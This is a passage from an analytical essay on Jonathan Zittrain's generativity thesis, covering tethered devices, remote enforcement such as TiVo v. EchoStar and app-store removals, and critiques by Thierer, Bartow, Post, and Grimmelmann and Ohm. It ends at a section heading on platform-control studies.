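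Even the low estimates are large, so there is good evidence for steps 2 and 3, but there is little for steps 4 and 5. Zittrain had no study of why people bought one device rather than another. He cites a December 2005 survey in which 81% of home computers lacked basic protection such as an up-to-date virus scanner or a working firewall. He uses it to show how exposed people were, but it also suggests that most of them were not yet very worried. People were also still buying PCs, and a forecast he quotes had the number in use worldwide reaching 2 billion by 2011.

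### One disaster or a thousand cuts

Zittrain describes two ways the public might lose patience. The first is a single watershed attack, in which a worm spreads through a flaw in popular web servers and another in web browsers, waits a day or two, and then erases every infected hard drive around the world at the same moment. Airlines can't check passengers in, payroll systems stop, and small medical offices that never made backups lose their records.

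Zittrain thought this was plausible but would require an unlucky combination of motive and timing. Terrorists want to frighten people, and a software failure is less frightening than a bomb. Criminals who make a living from hijacked computers have no reason to destroy them.

Zittrain considered the second route, slow attrition, more likely. Much of the bad software of the time was not clearly a virus. A Jessica Simpson screensaver showed pictures of her, but it also redirected web searches and installed spyware that the user could not remove. Virus scanners struggle with programs like this because the problem is often how little the user was told. Zittrain himself used VNC, a legitimate program for controlling one computer from another, until a flaw in it let a stranger in and he watched his mouse pointer move by itself. He pulled the plug and reinstalled everything.

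Zittrain argued that enough experiences like this make less skilled users distrust all new code and ask for devices on which they can do less damage. This slow route to lock-down is also harder to test than the sudden one. If millions of people move to closed devices over ten years, the reason may be security, but it may also be price, convenience or a better screen.

### What replaces the open PC

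The first replacement is the tethered appliance, which only its maker can change after sale. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), Zittrain contrasts it with a toaster, which stays the same once someone has bought it. The maker of a TiVo can add or remove features remotely after the sale, so the buyer has paid for something more like a rental.

Makers often have commercial reasons to prefer this arrangement. Microsoft made money on Windows by selling copies, so every outside program made its product more valuable. It sold the Xbox 360 at a loss and made the money back on games, so it had to control who could publish them. According to Zittrain, the Xbox had as much computing power as a PC and was taking over some of a PC's jobs.

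The PC itself could also become an appliance. Windows XP showed a warning when someone tried to run a program without a recognised digital signature, but most people had no way of knowing whether to run it. Zittrain expected the operating system's maker to decide for them next. This could grow into what he called a "license to code", under which programmers would first have to prove their identity and might later have to submit their work for testing. If an approved program did something a government disliked, the government could tell the operating system's maker to treat it as a virus.

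The third replacement is the hosted service, software that runs on a company's computers and that users reach through a web browser. These services can be open to outsiders. Google let other websites build on its maps, and people used them to plot running routes and traffic cameras. But each site needed a key from Google, which could cancel it at any time and for any reason. Such a service is contingently generative, meaning it is open to outside contributions only as long as the controller allows them. Zittrain thought it would be foolhardy to build a business on these terms. Many companies have since done so, which suggests he underestimated how much risk developers would accept.

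Zittrain did not object to appliances themselves, but he valued having PCs alongside them because the alternative discouraged manufacturers from restricting their products too much. If TiVo restricted its recorder too much, viewers could install free recording software on a PC. But people buy computers to do particular jobs, and hardly anyone would buy one just to discourage TiVo from adding restrictions.

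### Acting on devices people already own

Lock-down matters even to someone who cares little about new software, because it threatens more than innovation. The tether, the vendor's continuing connection to the device, lets the vendor change the device against the owner's wishes, and a court or government can order the vendor to do so.

Vendors had already started disabling hardware and removing features remotely. Just before the Super Bowl in January 2001, the satellite company DirecTV broadcast a signal that permanently disabled hacked access cards. According to some reports, the signal wrote "Game Over" into their memory. In 2003 an Apple update removed an iTunes feature that let people stream their music to others over the internet.

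Zittrain called the extreme case "perfect enforcement." One of its three forms is preemption, which means designing a product so that it cannot do the forbidden thing. Microsoft's Zune music player let owners beam songs to each other, but the recipient could play a song only three times or for three days. A speed bump works on the same principle. Preemption requires a device that the owner can't easily alter, but the device doesn't have to be tethered.

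Specific injunction means changing a device after sale to carry out a particular decision. Suppose a court finds that a television programme defamed someone. If viewers had recorded it on video cassettes, the broadcaster would pay damages and the viewers would keep their tapes. But a court could have the whole programme, or just the offending minute, deleted from every connected recorder, or only from those of certain users.

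Surveillance means using a device to monitor its owner. TiVo could tell that viewers had replayed Janet Jackson's "wardrobe malfunction" at the 2004 Super Bowl three times as often as any other moment. The FBI secretly ordered a carmaker to switch on the microphone in a car's emergency-assistance system so that agents could listen to the people inside. The public learned of the order only because the carmaker objected.

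Zittrain raises several objections to better enforcement, though he takes seriously the argument that it is good when the laws are good. One is that other governments can use the same technology. A feature that lets an American court delete a libel also lets a dictatorship delete a dissident's pamphlet, without any redesign. He also worries about errors. A US-sponsored service that helped Iranians get around censorship tried to block pornography by rejecting any address that contained the letters "ass", and so blocked usembassy.state.gov. If a mistaken order is carried out on every tethered device, there may be no copies left with which to correct it later. Finally, mass enforcement used to need many people, some of whom would refuse or leak information, whereas with tethered devices a government may need to persuade only one company.

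The legal scholar Randal Picker drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if a company can easily revise a product that helps people infringe copyright, the law should give it a continuing duty to do so, and should make it risky to release such products without keeping the ability to revise them. Zittrain replied that this would punish open-source projects, which have no central owner to distribute the changes, and would push all software makers to keep exclusive control. In his 2008 chapter, he did concede to Picker's side that if courts can recall a product later, they can be more generous about allowing its release.

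### TiVo v. EchoStar

Zittrain's leading example of a specific injunction came from TiVo's 2004 patent suit against the satellite television company EchoStar. A Texas jury found that EchoStar's video recorders used TiVo's inventions, and in August 2006 the court ordered EchoStar to disable recording and playback within thirty days in all but 192,708 of the millions of boxes that customers already had. Courts had long been able to seize infringing goods, but in practice they did not search people's homes for them, so seizures stopped at warehouses. EchoStar's boxes regularly contacted the company for new software, so it could disable them with one update.

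Zittrain reports a precedent of sorts from 2001, when a federal court found that AOL had breached a settlement by including another company's music player in its software. The court ordered AOL to remove the player from users' copies through an online update.

When Zittrain's book went to press, EchoStar had appealed and the order was on hold, and the mass shutdown never happened. In January 2008 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld part of the verdict. By then EchoStar had sent redesigned software to the boxes and argued that they no longer infringed. The trial judge held the company in contempt in 2009. In April 2011 the full Federal Circuit threw out the contempt finding based on continued infringement, but agreed that EchoStar had disobeyed the order to disable the recorders. Twelve days later EchoStar and its sister company Dish Network agreed to pay TiVo $500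 million.

The case supports Zittrain's claim about what a court is willing to order, but not his claim about what happens to customers. EchoStar had a strong incentive to protect its subscribers' recorders, and it used the tether to keep them working. The threat of a shutdown mainly gave TiVo more leverage in the settlement.

A case closer to his fears came in July 2009, when Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the seller had not had the right to sell them. Zittrain had predicted that e-books would be vulnerable to such deletions. Amazon refunded the customers, apologised, and promised in a legal settlement not to do it again, with exceptions that included orders from a court or regulator.

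### Governments and app stores

Governments have used app stores more than remote deletion. When the iPhone's App Store opened a few months after Zittrain's book came out, governments could approach a single company about what millions of people could install. In 2017 Apple removed many VPN apps, which people use to get around censorship, from its Chinese store. In September 2021 Apple and Google withdrew an app in which allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny recommended candidates, after the authorities had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. Apple's transparency report for 2022 lists 1,474 apps removed at governments' demand, 1,435 of them in China. These totals include removals for more ordinary reasons, such as unlicensed games, as well as political censorship, so they do not measure repression directly.

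A test came in the United States in October 2025, involving ICEBlock, a free iPhone app that let people report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents and see reports from nearby. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the app's removal because it put agents at risk. Apple took it down the same day, citing information from law enforcement about safety risks. The developer, Joshua Aaron, denied that the app was dangerous and compared it to map apps that let drivers report speed traps.

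Apple also removed similar apps, including one that only archived videos of ICE operations, and Google removed another sighting app from its store. In December 2025 Aaron sued Bondi and other officials, arguing that they had violated the First Amendment by pressuring Apple to suppress lawful speech.

Zittrain's basic prediction holds up well in the case of ICEBlock. A government that wanted to stop the app went to Apple, which controlled its distribution, and did not have to pursue the programmer or the users. This happened in a country with independent courts, and faster than he might have expected, because officials needed only to ask. The specific injunctions he described came after a judge had heard both sides, but Apple removed ICEBlock without a hearing, and its developer, Joshua Aaron, had to go to court afterwards.

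But this was less than perfect enforcement, because Apple blocked new downloads without removing the app from phones that already had it. Anyone could also still publish the same kind of information on a website. The removal was as effective as it was mainly because most American iPhone owners have no other practical way to install an app, and less because of the remote connection. A phone maker could go further and delete an app from people's phones on a government's orders, but these cases include no example of that.

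### Remedies and their costs

Zittrain told defenders of openness to accept some control to avoid something worse. He proposed a "generativity principle", under which any change to the internet or the PC should be made where it does the least harm to generative possibilities. He tried to apply this principle in his remedies.

Zittrain's best-known proposal is a computer with two modes. In 2006 he called them "safe" and "experimental", and in *Stopping the Future of the Internet* (2008) they became the Green PC and the Red PC, two virtual machines on one piece of hardware. A user would keep tax returns and trusted programs on Green and try new things on Red. If Red went wrong, a reset button would return it to a safe state and Green would be untouched. Libraries and employers could then let people install software without risking important data.

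Zittrain lists the problems himself, and is unusually frank for an inventor. Users would have to decide which programs belonged on Green, and if they could do that well they would hardly need two machines. An infected Red PC could still send spam to everyone else. The wall between the two machines would also get in the way of useful work, since people want to edit a downloaded song in one program and put it into a presentation in another. He still concluded that the idea was worth trying in order to buy time.

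His second remedy was to pool information about what programs do. Zittrain and colleagues at Harvard and Oxford had started a project called StopBadware and a small program, Herdict, which volunteers would run on their PCs. Before installing a program, a user could see how many other machines ran it, how long it had been around, whether self-described experts used it, and whether it seemed to cause crashes or pop-up advertisements. The user would still decide whether to install it, and no company would have a veto.

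The system puts new programs at a disadvantage. Zittrain suggested that a cautious user might wait if a program did not exist last week and is suddenly popular. That description fits a fast-spreading virus, but also a successful new program such as VisiCalc, which would have had no record on its first day. Criminals who control thousands of PCs could also feed the system false reports. Volunteers also have to trust whoever collects the data, because the software works much like spyware, though for a better purpose.

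Zittrain wanted PC users to help police bad code, and his social model for this was Wikipedia. Anyone can vandalise a Wikipedia article, but anyone else can restore the old version in a few clicks, and the editors settle most disputes among themselves without going to court. Zittrain saw the same spirit in the computer scientists who worked together to stop the Morris worm.

His examples from outside Wikipedia show how rough this kind of justice can be. In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie began publishing a list of internet addresses that he believed were sending spam. Hotmail adopted the list in 1999, so one man's judgement could stop a server's users from writing to anyone at Hotmail. People on the list often did not know why their mail had vanished, and had no easy way to appeal. When a spammer moved on, the next owner of the address inherited the ban. Later, Google and StopBadware began to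 put warnings on search results for infected sites. After a warning appeared, visits plummeted at the site of one small clothing shop, which had not known that hackers had infected it. The warnings got owners to clean up their sites, but thousands appealed within days and overwhelmed StopBadware's researchers. Zittrain hoped that persuasion would make such groups behave fairly, with law as a fallback.

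Zittrain's least popular proposal among his allies was to relax network neutrality. If internet providers screened out viruses and cut off hijacked PCs until their owners cleaned them, people would have less reason to want locked-down machines. Many defenders of the open internet opposed all filtering because a filter built for viruses can block other things too. Zittrain called that risk speculative and thought the danger from locked-down PCs was more real. He argued that people could get around a provider that abused its filter as long as they could run any software they liked. However, providers had little reason to take part, because customers who were cut off would complain and need help cleaning their machines.

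Zittrain suggested changing these incentives by adjusting legal liability. A company that decides what may run on its device should be liable for what goes wrong, as TiVo is when a recorder fails. A company that leaves its system open should have fewer obligations, perhaps only to provide tools that show users what their machines are sending and to whom. Full liability for open systems would backfire, because their makers would protect themselves by screening everyone's software.

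### What would prove him right or wrong

Four of Zittrain's claims are specific enough to test. The first is that security drives closure. If so, we would expect companies to tighten their rules in response to real attacks, with restrictions that roughly fit the threat. A rule that also blocks harmless competitors, or earns the company a fee on every sale, suggests a different motive. Whether the restrictions make people safer is a separate question, since a company can sincerely adopt a measure that fails.

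Zittrain also claims that there is a mass "demand for" lock-down among users. Sales figures alone cannot show this, because someone may buy a closed phone for its camera and put up with its restrictions. Better evidence would be which of two similar devices people choose when the two differ mainly in openness, or how many people switch off a restriction when they can.

The claim that outside innovation falls is the hardest to check, because a closed platform can have a huge number of apps and still reject unusual ones, and nobody can count the programs that developers never wrote. Here too, the best available evidence would come from platforms that changed their rules.

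Zittrain's last claim is that states will use the tether between vendors and devices. China, Russia and the United States have all used app stores to keep people from getting certain software. There is much less evidence of states using the tether to remove what people already have on their devices, and a fair count should also include the demands that companies refused.

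## The reply that open and closed systems can coexist

Zittrain opened his 2008 book with two Apple products that Steve Jobs had introduced thirty years apart. The Apple II ran anyone's programs, while the first iPhone ran only Apple's. Zittrain called the iPhone "sterile" and feared that many other devices would become sterile too. A few months after the book came out, Apple let outsiders write iPhone apps. Several reviewers liked the concept of generativity but thought the forecast was wrong, or at least too gloomy. They argued that people could own both kinds of device, and that someone else's closed phone did no harm to anyone who preferred an open one.

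### The iPhone from 2007 to 2010

The iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007. Jobs had said that Apple would decide everything on it, because nobody wants to load three apps and then find that the phone no longer makes calls. Shortly before the launch, he told outside programmers that they could write web pages for people to open in the phone's browser, which he called a "very sweet solution". The legal scholars Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010) report in *Dr. Generative* that the developers in the audience, who had been cheering minutes earlier, responded with nervous silence. Apple's own weather and stock programs ran directly on the phone, whereas a web page could not even take a picture with the phone's camera.

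Some iPhone owners broke the restrictions ("jailbreaking"), and Apple threatened to disable their phones. In March 2008 Jobs announced a kit for writing native iPhone programs, and the App Store opened on July 11, just over a year after the phone went on sale. Stanford CIS (2008) attributed the reversal partly to public outrage. Grimmelmann and Ohm think Apple's engineers were already working on the kit while Jobs was recommending web pages instead. Zittrain had time to add only a bracketed sentence to his book, noting that a promised kit "may allow others to program the iPhone with Apple's permission".

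By January 2010 developers had written more than 100,000 iPhone apps, and users had downloaded them three billion times. One app identified songs playing nearby, and another turned the phone into a wind instrument played by blowing into the microphone. The blogger Jason Kottke listed devices that the iPhone was starting to replace, including cameras, games consoles, satellite navigation units and e-book readers. Grimmelmann and Ohm thought this was awkward for Zittrain's forecast but excellent evidence for his theory, because the phone had become far more useful once people outside Apple could program it.

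Apple still reviewed every app. It rejected a dictionary for containing swear words, and it kept out Google Voice, which offered cheap calls and in some ways better voicemail than Apple's. The FCC opened an inquiry into the Google Voice decision. So either side could cite the same phone as evidence, by pointing to what Apple let in or what it kept out.

### Thierer's "false choice"

The libertarian policy analyst Thierer (2009), in *Cato Unbound Debate*, pointed out that Lawrence Lessig had made a similar forecast in 1999, when he warned that cyberspace was becoming a perfect tool of control. Thierer argued that the opposite had happened and that Lessig had not appreciated how quickly and unpredictably software-based markets change.

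Thierer reviewed Zittrain's book in March 2008, before the App Store opened, and accused Zittrain of offering a "false choice" between an open future and a closed one. Thierer owned an expensive phone that would run almost anything, but the more he tinkered with it, the slower and less reliable it became. His wife wanted a phone for calls and occasional email. Older people could buy a version of the Jitterbug with just three buttons, including one that called an operator and another that called the emergency services. Their choices didn't stop Thierer from buying the kind of phone he liked. At a public debate, he also got Zittrain to admit to carrying an iPhone.

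The economist Bruce Owen supplied the most serious part of this case, in a passage that Thierer quotes at length. Zittrain expected users to overreact to security problems and give up too much openness. Owen answered that cautious people were already protecting themselves in smaller ways, such as installing security software. Careless owners harm others by letting criminals use their machines, but cautious owners also help others by keeping their machines out of criminals' reach. Nobody pays them for that help, so people might as easily be too careless as too cautious. Owen called which way they err an empirical question. He added that companies have a reason to sell flexibility as long as users value it.

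Owen is right that Zittrain had not shown that users would overreact. Owen's last point is weaker, because Zittrain's worry was that buyers cannot value software that nobody has thought of yet. A company can profit from selling flexibility that customers want today, but it has much less reason to supply flexibility whose benefits will emerge unexpectedly in ten years.

On his blog, Technology Liberation Front (2009), Thierer claimed that phones were becoming more open. By the end of that year he could point to the Droid, a Motorola phone that ran Google's open-source Android system and let its owner install apps from outside Google's store. He asked how such a phone could exist if closed systems were winning.

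Thierer also acknowledged the drawbacks of openness. In February 2010 he passed on another writer's complaint that the new Google Earth app would not run on the Droid, a phone less than four months old, because it had an older version of Android. Apple, by contrast, sent each major upgrade to all iPhone owners at once. A year later, Technology Liberation Front's *Virginia Postrel Takes on the Zittrain Thesis* (2011) took up the writer Virginia Postrel's argument that machines made for tinkerers leave everyone else dependent on experts. She observed that even people who make things by hand hardly ever spin their own fibres or thresh their own wheat. Thierer still said he would not own an iPhone "in a million years", but he thought owning one was perfectly sensible for the people who did.

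Two of Thierer's predictions have held up less well than the Droid example. He thought demand for simple, closed devices was largely generational and would fade as people who had grown up with computers became grandparents, but the generation after his grew up with app stores. He also opposed Zittrain's suggestion that companies that invite outside software should have to treat it neutrally from then on, because he expected a company that opened its platform and then shut it to "pay dearly" in the market. No one has really tested this, since Apple has never closed the App Store. It has removed apps one at a time or in groups, and most customers have no reason to notice.

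### What users want from a tether

In *A Portrait of the Internet as a Young Man*, the law professor Bartow (2010) called the opposition between generative and tethered technology a "false binary". She pointed out that she could not have downloaded Zittrain's book without an operating system, a browser and a document reader that updated themselves over the internet. Without automatic updates, she would have had to patch each one by hand, which takes time and some skill, and unpatched programs soon become useless. A PC that accepts these updates is tethered but still runs whatever its owner installs.

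Zittrain thought users would trade openness for security, but Bartow suspects they mostly want their machines to work. Her example is America Online in the 1990s, when customers who wanted to check their email had to wait for updates and artwork to download. The writer Anne Lamott was furious with AOL, which had sold unlimited access to more people than its servers could handle. Her anger had nothing to do with viruses. If Bartow is right, users will object to anything that stops them from using their machines, whether the cause is a virus or a company's restrictions.

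Bartow makes a similar point about OnStar, an emergency service for drivers that depends on a permanent connection to the car. Zittrain had warned that police could use such a connection to listen in. Bartow replies that OnStar's customers want somebody to call an ambulance after a crash, and that being able to reprogram the system would not help them. She wants the law to require OnStar to explain the surveillance risk in plain language. She thinks strong consumer protection law could deal with many of the problems Zittrain describes, and she complains that he barely mentions it.

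Bartow does not dispute the security threat, and remarks that she has never seen a scholar in the field seriously question it. But she quotes Tim Wu, who expected the economics of the media industries, which have long tended towards central control, to shape the internet more than demand for safe appliances would. This challenges Zittrain's explanation of why platforms would close, but it gives little reason to expect them to stay open. If companies close their platforms because control is profitable, they may do so even when users are not worried about security.

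She also points out who is harmed when people abuse open systems. Attackers, apparently from the loose group Anonymous, filled an epilepsy support forum with flashing animations meant to trigger migraines and seizures. Others knocked feminist blogs offline. People who run small forums often can't afford the protection that large companies can buy, and Bartow found nothing in Zittrain's book aimed at stopping such attacks.

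As for the iPhone, she wrote that Apple had largely solved the problem "without the intervention of cyberlaw", and that competition from Google's phone gave Apple every reason to keep its customers happy. That was reasonable in 2010, but competition protects only the uses that many customers know about and would miss.

### Post's doubts about the forecast

David Post, another law professor, agreed with Zittrain about nearly everything except the outcome. In *The Theory of Generativity*, Post (2010) argued that the internet outgrew other networks and became "the Internet" because it was generative, meaning that anyone could add to it. He also wrote that "Generativity is vulnerability," accepting that the internet's strength was also its weakness.

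Post remained sceptical of most dystopian predictions, including this one. People had announced the death of the internet many times. He suspected that law professors had a professional interest in such announcements, because nobody needs what they offer when everything is going well. His main objection was to Zittrain's claim that generative systems cannot sustain themselves under this sort of pressure. Post did not see how anyone could know that. Complicated systems are often hard to steer, and programmers might get round a lock-down in ways nobody can now imagine.

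This is a good reason to be less confident in Zittrain's forecast, but not to be confident in the opposite one. Post seems to have recognized this. He wrote that he found the argument more persuasive over time and wished his libertarian friends would take it more seriously.

Post was responding particularly to Thierer, who had cited the App Store's 100,000 apps and two billion downloads as proof that closed platforms innovate. Post agreed that they might, but said the store was unlikely to offer people in China a tool for getting past their government's censorship. He argued that a generative system is valuable partly because it allows changes that nobody can control, and that libertarians especially should care about this. In 2017, Apple removed VPN apps from the App Store in China, which supported his prediction.

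### Grimmelmann and Ohm's "generative enough"

Grimmelmann and Ohm wrote the most developed version of the reply. They called generativity the best available theory of what makes the internet special, but complained that Zittrain sorts technologies into lists without ever explaining how to recognise it. For example, he puts Google Maps in the middle, although it is easier to search than a paper atlas and, unlike the atlas, lets programmers build new services on top of it. He also accepts that some openness has to go to save the rest, without saying how to tell a good compromise from a bad one. They suspected that he relied on intuition as much as on his theory.

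They proposed to restate his idea as "generativity is essential but can never be absolute", and drew three corollaries from it.

Generativity is one virtue among several. When Amazon deleted *1984* from people's Kindles, the best objections concerned freedom and dignity, and would have applied equally if nobody had wanted to program a Kindle. Grimmelmann and Ohm noticed that Zittrain conflates being tethered to a manufacturer with being closed to outside software, though a device can be one without the other. A PC that updates itself is tethered but open to outside software. Owners of the portable navigation units of the time could not modify them at all, but few of the units connected to their makers for updates. Grimmelmann and Ohm guessed that Zittrain worried more about the PC. If so, he was worried about power over users, which is separate from generativity.

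They also applied his five factors to the original iPhone. It gave users a lot of leverage, was easy to master, and soon became cheap enough to be accessible, but it did badly on adaptability and transferability. "Three out of five ain't bad," they concluded. This is a little unfair to Zittrain, who had said that a serious lack of any one factor usually reduces overall generativity. Nobody could write a new program for that phone and pass it on, so its other qualities could not make up for much.

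Their second corollary is that a system which is generative enough is good enough. They argue this from the Apple II, Zittrain's own favourite example. Buyers of earlier hobbyist computers such as the Altair had to solder together a kit of parts before they could program anything. In principle this gave them more freedom, because they could alter the machine as they built it. Apple sold its computer already assembled, and its owners could not easily upgrade the processor. But they all had the same basic machine to write for, and they could start programming on the first evening without the risks of soldering. By restricting what people could do with the hardware, Apple made it possible for many more of them to do things with software.

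Programming languages involve the same trade-off. Assembly language, which is close to the machine's own code, gives programmers the finest control, but it is so laborious that most people are better off with a language that uses words like WHILE and NEXT. C lets a program write to almost any part of a PC's memory, which is powerful but also a common source of the bugs that viruses exploit. Java's designers removed that power and eliminated many of those bugs.

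These examples show that a limit in one place can raise generativity overall, but they help less in judging the App Store, because its limits are of a different kind. The Apple II's circuit board restricted every programmer equally. Buyers knew about it in advance, and Apple could not change it after they took the machine home. No one at Apple decided whether to allow VisiCalc. App review depends on Apple's judgement of each program, and Apple can change its mind. One could accept everything Grimmelmann and Ohm say about soldering and still object to app review.

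Their third corollary is that generativity belongs to the whole ecosystem, and that it is a mistake to demand it of every part. They looked at this in three ways:

- **Across layers.** A phone company might block everything except web pages, and its customers could still edit Wikipedia. In the other direction, the online game World of Warcraft gives players little room to change it, but it runs on the internet without making the internet any less open.
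- **Across devices.** Nobody can reprogram a digital watch, and it doesn't matter, because its owner can get a computer. In 2010 the iPhone had at least five serious rivals with app stores of their own, and some of them also let people install apps from elsewhere. Grimmelmann and Ohm therefore thought it premature to force Apple to open up.
- **Across time.** Zittrain described a pattern that begins with an open system and ends with a closed one. They saw a cycle, in which old systems close and wither while new open ones appear. Policymakers should make sure there is always room for the next one, which they compared to raising children rather than keeping a patient on life support.

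They compared the App Store with Wikipedia, Zittrain's model of good self-government, to show how hard the judgements are. Wikipedia's editors quickly undo many changes and ban some contributors. For almost a year, on the founder's orders, they kept out the news that kidnappers in Afghanistan were holding a *New York Times* reporter. Apple's defenders could justify its review of apps in much the same terms, since both platforms need somebody to deal with spammers and settle disputes.

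The obvious difference is that a Wikipedia edit normally appears before anyone reviews it, while an app has to pass review before anyone can try it. Grimmelmann and Ohm concede in a footnote that filtering in advance damages generativity more than stepping in later, and that Zittrain could have used this point to make a stronger case against the iPhone. But even this difference is one of degree. In 2009, Bartow reports, Wikipedia announced that an experienced editor would have to approve changes to articles about living people before the public saw them.

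Apple launched the iPad while their review was in press, and they added an epilogue about it. They were optimistic, partly because the iPad was still a supplement to a PC and not a replacement for it. But they worried that Apple was so secretive about its rules that developers might become afraid to invest in new ideas. Apple had also rejected Scratch, a program children use to make their own games and animations, and they worried that young people would have fewer ways to discover programming.

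### Zittrain's answer

Zittrain acknowledged that the App Store had changed things. In *Policing the boundaries of a "contingently generative" device*, an August blog post, Zittrain (2008) wrote that the iPhone had come some way, but that Apple still reserved the right to define everything on the phone. He had already called web services like Google Maps "contingently generative", and now he applied the term to a device that people owned. In an interview, Battelle Media's *The Future of The Internet (And How to Stop It)* (2011), he explained that such a phone runs outside code after approval, "and then until it doesn't".

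In that interview, he said the choice between the sterile iPhone and the chaotic PC had seemed stark when he wrote his book. He conceded that the App Store had since led to a "software renaissance" and that Apple mostly used its power with restraint. But in a longer extract, in Memex's *Zittrain and contingent generativity*, he argued that the total number of apps hides the absence of whole categories. Apple allowed no file-sharing between users, no rival email programs and only limited browsers, because these could disrupt its own business or that of its partners or regulators.

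In a February 2010 newspaper article, Zittrain asked readers to imagine earlier inventions going through the same process. The web began as an app written by a computer scientist who worked for no hardware or software company. Wikipedia once had seven articles, and its founders hoped strangers would write the rest. He asked whether a reviewer would have thought either worth approving. The question is effective but slightly loaded, since Apple has approved many pointless apps, including a $999.99 one that only displayed a picture of a gem and was later removed. A reviewer would probably have approved a tiny encyclopedia. The inventions that need an open platform are the ones that threaten somebody, as file-sharing did.

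He also explained why he did not expect competition to fix this. People chose iPhones because they were elegant and worked, and because Apple's review gave them some protection against bad software, so competition would give them more devices of the same kind. The generative PC might even be the exception. Zittrain (2009), in *Law and Technology*, summed up his book's thesis as being that the open computing of the previous thirty years was an "anomaly". By November 2011, Zittrain (2011) was announcing that the PC was dead and that power was moving rapidly from users and developers to the companies that make operating systems.

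### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is about two questions, and the first is whether permission that someone can withdraw counts as openness. Thierer judged a platform by what its users could get, and by that standard the App Store was clearly open enough. Zittrain asked what would happen to an app that the platform's owner disliked. The answer makes little practical difference for games, musical instruments and most other phone apps, and developers have invested heavily without any guarantee. It matters a great deal to someone writing a tool for evading censorship, or a competitor to one of Apple's own products. Zittrain and Post have the stronger argument here, because developers are most likely to lose permission when they make something that a powerful company or government wants to stop.

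Grimmelmann and Ohm could accept this and still not worry much, provided that people who want an open device can have one. Zittrain also considered the whole ecosystem, and wrote in 2010 that what is fine for a single device may be bad for the ecosystem. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on the second question, whether the open alternative survives if most users leave it.

An open device could remain on sale and still lose much of its value, because people who write software need users. Suppose a program costs $200,000 to write, and one in a hundred of the device's owners will pay $2 for it. Its author needs ten million owners to break even. If half of them switch to a closed device, nobody will write the program for money, although the remaining owners want it as much as before. Amateurs who work for fun would carry on, as they did with the early PC, but they also like to have users.

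A reader commenting on a blog post by Grimmelmann gave a small example. The makers of Camera+, an iPhone app, noticed that tapping the screen to take a picture shakes the phone, so they made the volume button work as a shutter. Apple removed the app for using the button in an unauthorised way. The makers could have offered this version to people with jailbroken phones, but almost all their customers were in the App Store, so they removed the feature and returned to the store. More than a year later, Apple added the same feature to its own camera app.

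The post, Laboratorium's *Zittrain vs. Zittrain* (2011), was about the Mac. Apple had announced that programs in its Mac App Store would have to run in a "sandbox", which stops them from accessing the rest of the computer. Zittrain called this a step towards locking down the PC. Grimmelmann replied that it was nearly the same as Zittrain's own Red and Green PC, since cautious users could stay in the store and everyone else could install what they liked. Zittrain agreed, "so long as one can install apps outside the App Store environment", but predicted that Apple would make this harder or stop it. Grimmelmann guessed that Apple would not try. Both were partly right, since Mac owners can still install programs from outside the store, but Apple has added steps for running software it has not checked.

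The figures on phones and PCs also partly support both sides. The research firm IDC counted about 260 million PCs shipped in 2024, roughly as many as in 2007, so a programmer who writes for the PC can reach about as many new machines as when the iPhone appeared. But manufacturers shipped more than 1.2 billion smartphones in 2024. StatCounter, which counts visits to a large sample of websites, found that phones and tablets overtook desktop and laptop computers in October 2016, with 51% of page views worldwide. By early 2025, phones alone had about 60%. Page views exclude time spent in apps, which probably understates the dominance of phones, but they also exclude much of the work people do on PCs outside a browser.

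The open PC has survived, as the critics said it would, but it is no longer where most people do most things online. An invention that depends on people carrying a camera and a location sensor everywhere has to run on a phone, and there are now fewer phone systems to choose from. Of the five rivals that Grimmelmann and Ohm counted on to restrain Apple, only Android is left, and the phone systems from BlackBerry, Microsoft, Nokia and Palm are gone. Android runs on roughly seven in ten of the world's phones, so users have not abandoned the more open system. In 2010 Zittrain called Android "a canary in the digital coal mine", and wondered whether its openness would last once people loaded bad apps and found that they could not make calls. The case for coexistence on phones now depends largely on whether Google keeps letting people install apps from outside its store.

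## The case for controlled platforms and the studies of innovation

The iPhone's defenders mostly argued that a closed phone did not harm people who preferred an open one. Platform owners and many management scholars go further, arguing that an owner who sets rules, reviews contributions and tightly controls the core technology makes the platform better for complementors as well as users. If they are right, some of what Zittrain feared as lock-down is just good management.

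Hardly anyone who favours controlled platforms wants to exclude outsiders altogether, so the dispute is about how an owner should treat them once it has let them in. MySpace, the social network that Facebook overtook, wrote every feature itself. *Innovation, Openness, and Platform Control* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2018) recounts that its cofounder Chris DeWolfe later said it should have picked five or ten features and left the rest to other people. *Opening Platforms* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2008) observed that platforms tend to drift towards a mixture of central control over the technology and shared responsibility among many firms for serving users.

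### Why an owner might turn complementors away

Atari is the usual cautionary tale. Its 2600 console sold very well at first, but Atari neither blocked outside game makers nor checked their games. Quaker Oats and the Chuck Wagon dog food brand both released games for it. Poor games flooded the market, and in 1983 the home video game industry crashed.

*Generativity Tension and Value Creation in Platform Ecosystems* (Cennamo and Santaló, 2019) describes the general problem as free riding. All the studios that make games for a console share its reputation. When one studio spends heavily on a good game, the improved reputation also benefits studios that spend little. Each studio is therefore tempted to spend less and rely on the others.

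Copying makes the temptation worse. *The Power of Generativity in Platform Systems*, an article for general readers by Cennamo and Santaló, describes a two-person team that worked for 14 months on an iPhone puzzle game. The game won an Apple design award, but clones appeared within six days of its release, and some climbed high in the App Store's rankings. Crowding can do damage even without copying. Stephane Kasriel, then head of the freelancing site Upwork, explained that if too many people bid for each job, prices fall, the best freelancers leave and clients lose interest.

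Bresnahan, Davis and Yin, in *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications*, also found that the early app stores attracted so many apps that matching them with the right users became difficult, which hurt entrepreneurial developers most. Some evidence suggests that control encourages cooperation. Zhang, Li and Tong, in *Platform Governance Matters*, reported that gatekeeping led complementors to share more knowledge with one another, and they objected to treating openness as "the holy grail of innovation".

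These problems are real, but the power to reject apps does not necessarily solve them. The puzzle game's clones appeared in the App Store, where Apple reviews every app. Several of the measures that Cennamo and Santaló credit for Apple's success reward good apps. Apple redesigned its search to help people discover new apps, promoted an "app of the day", and let developers keep 85% of the revenue from customers who stayed for more than a year. A platform owner could do all of this and still let people install any app from elsewhere.

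### Parker and Van Alstyne's model

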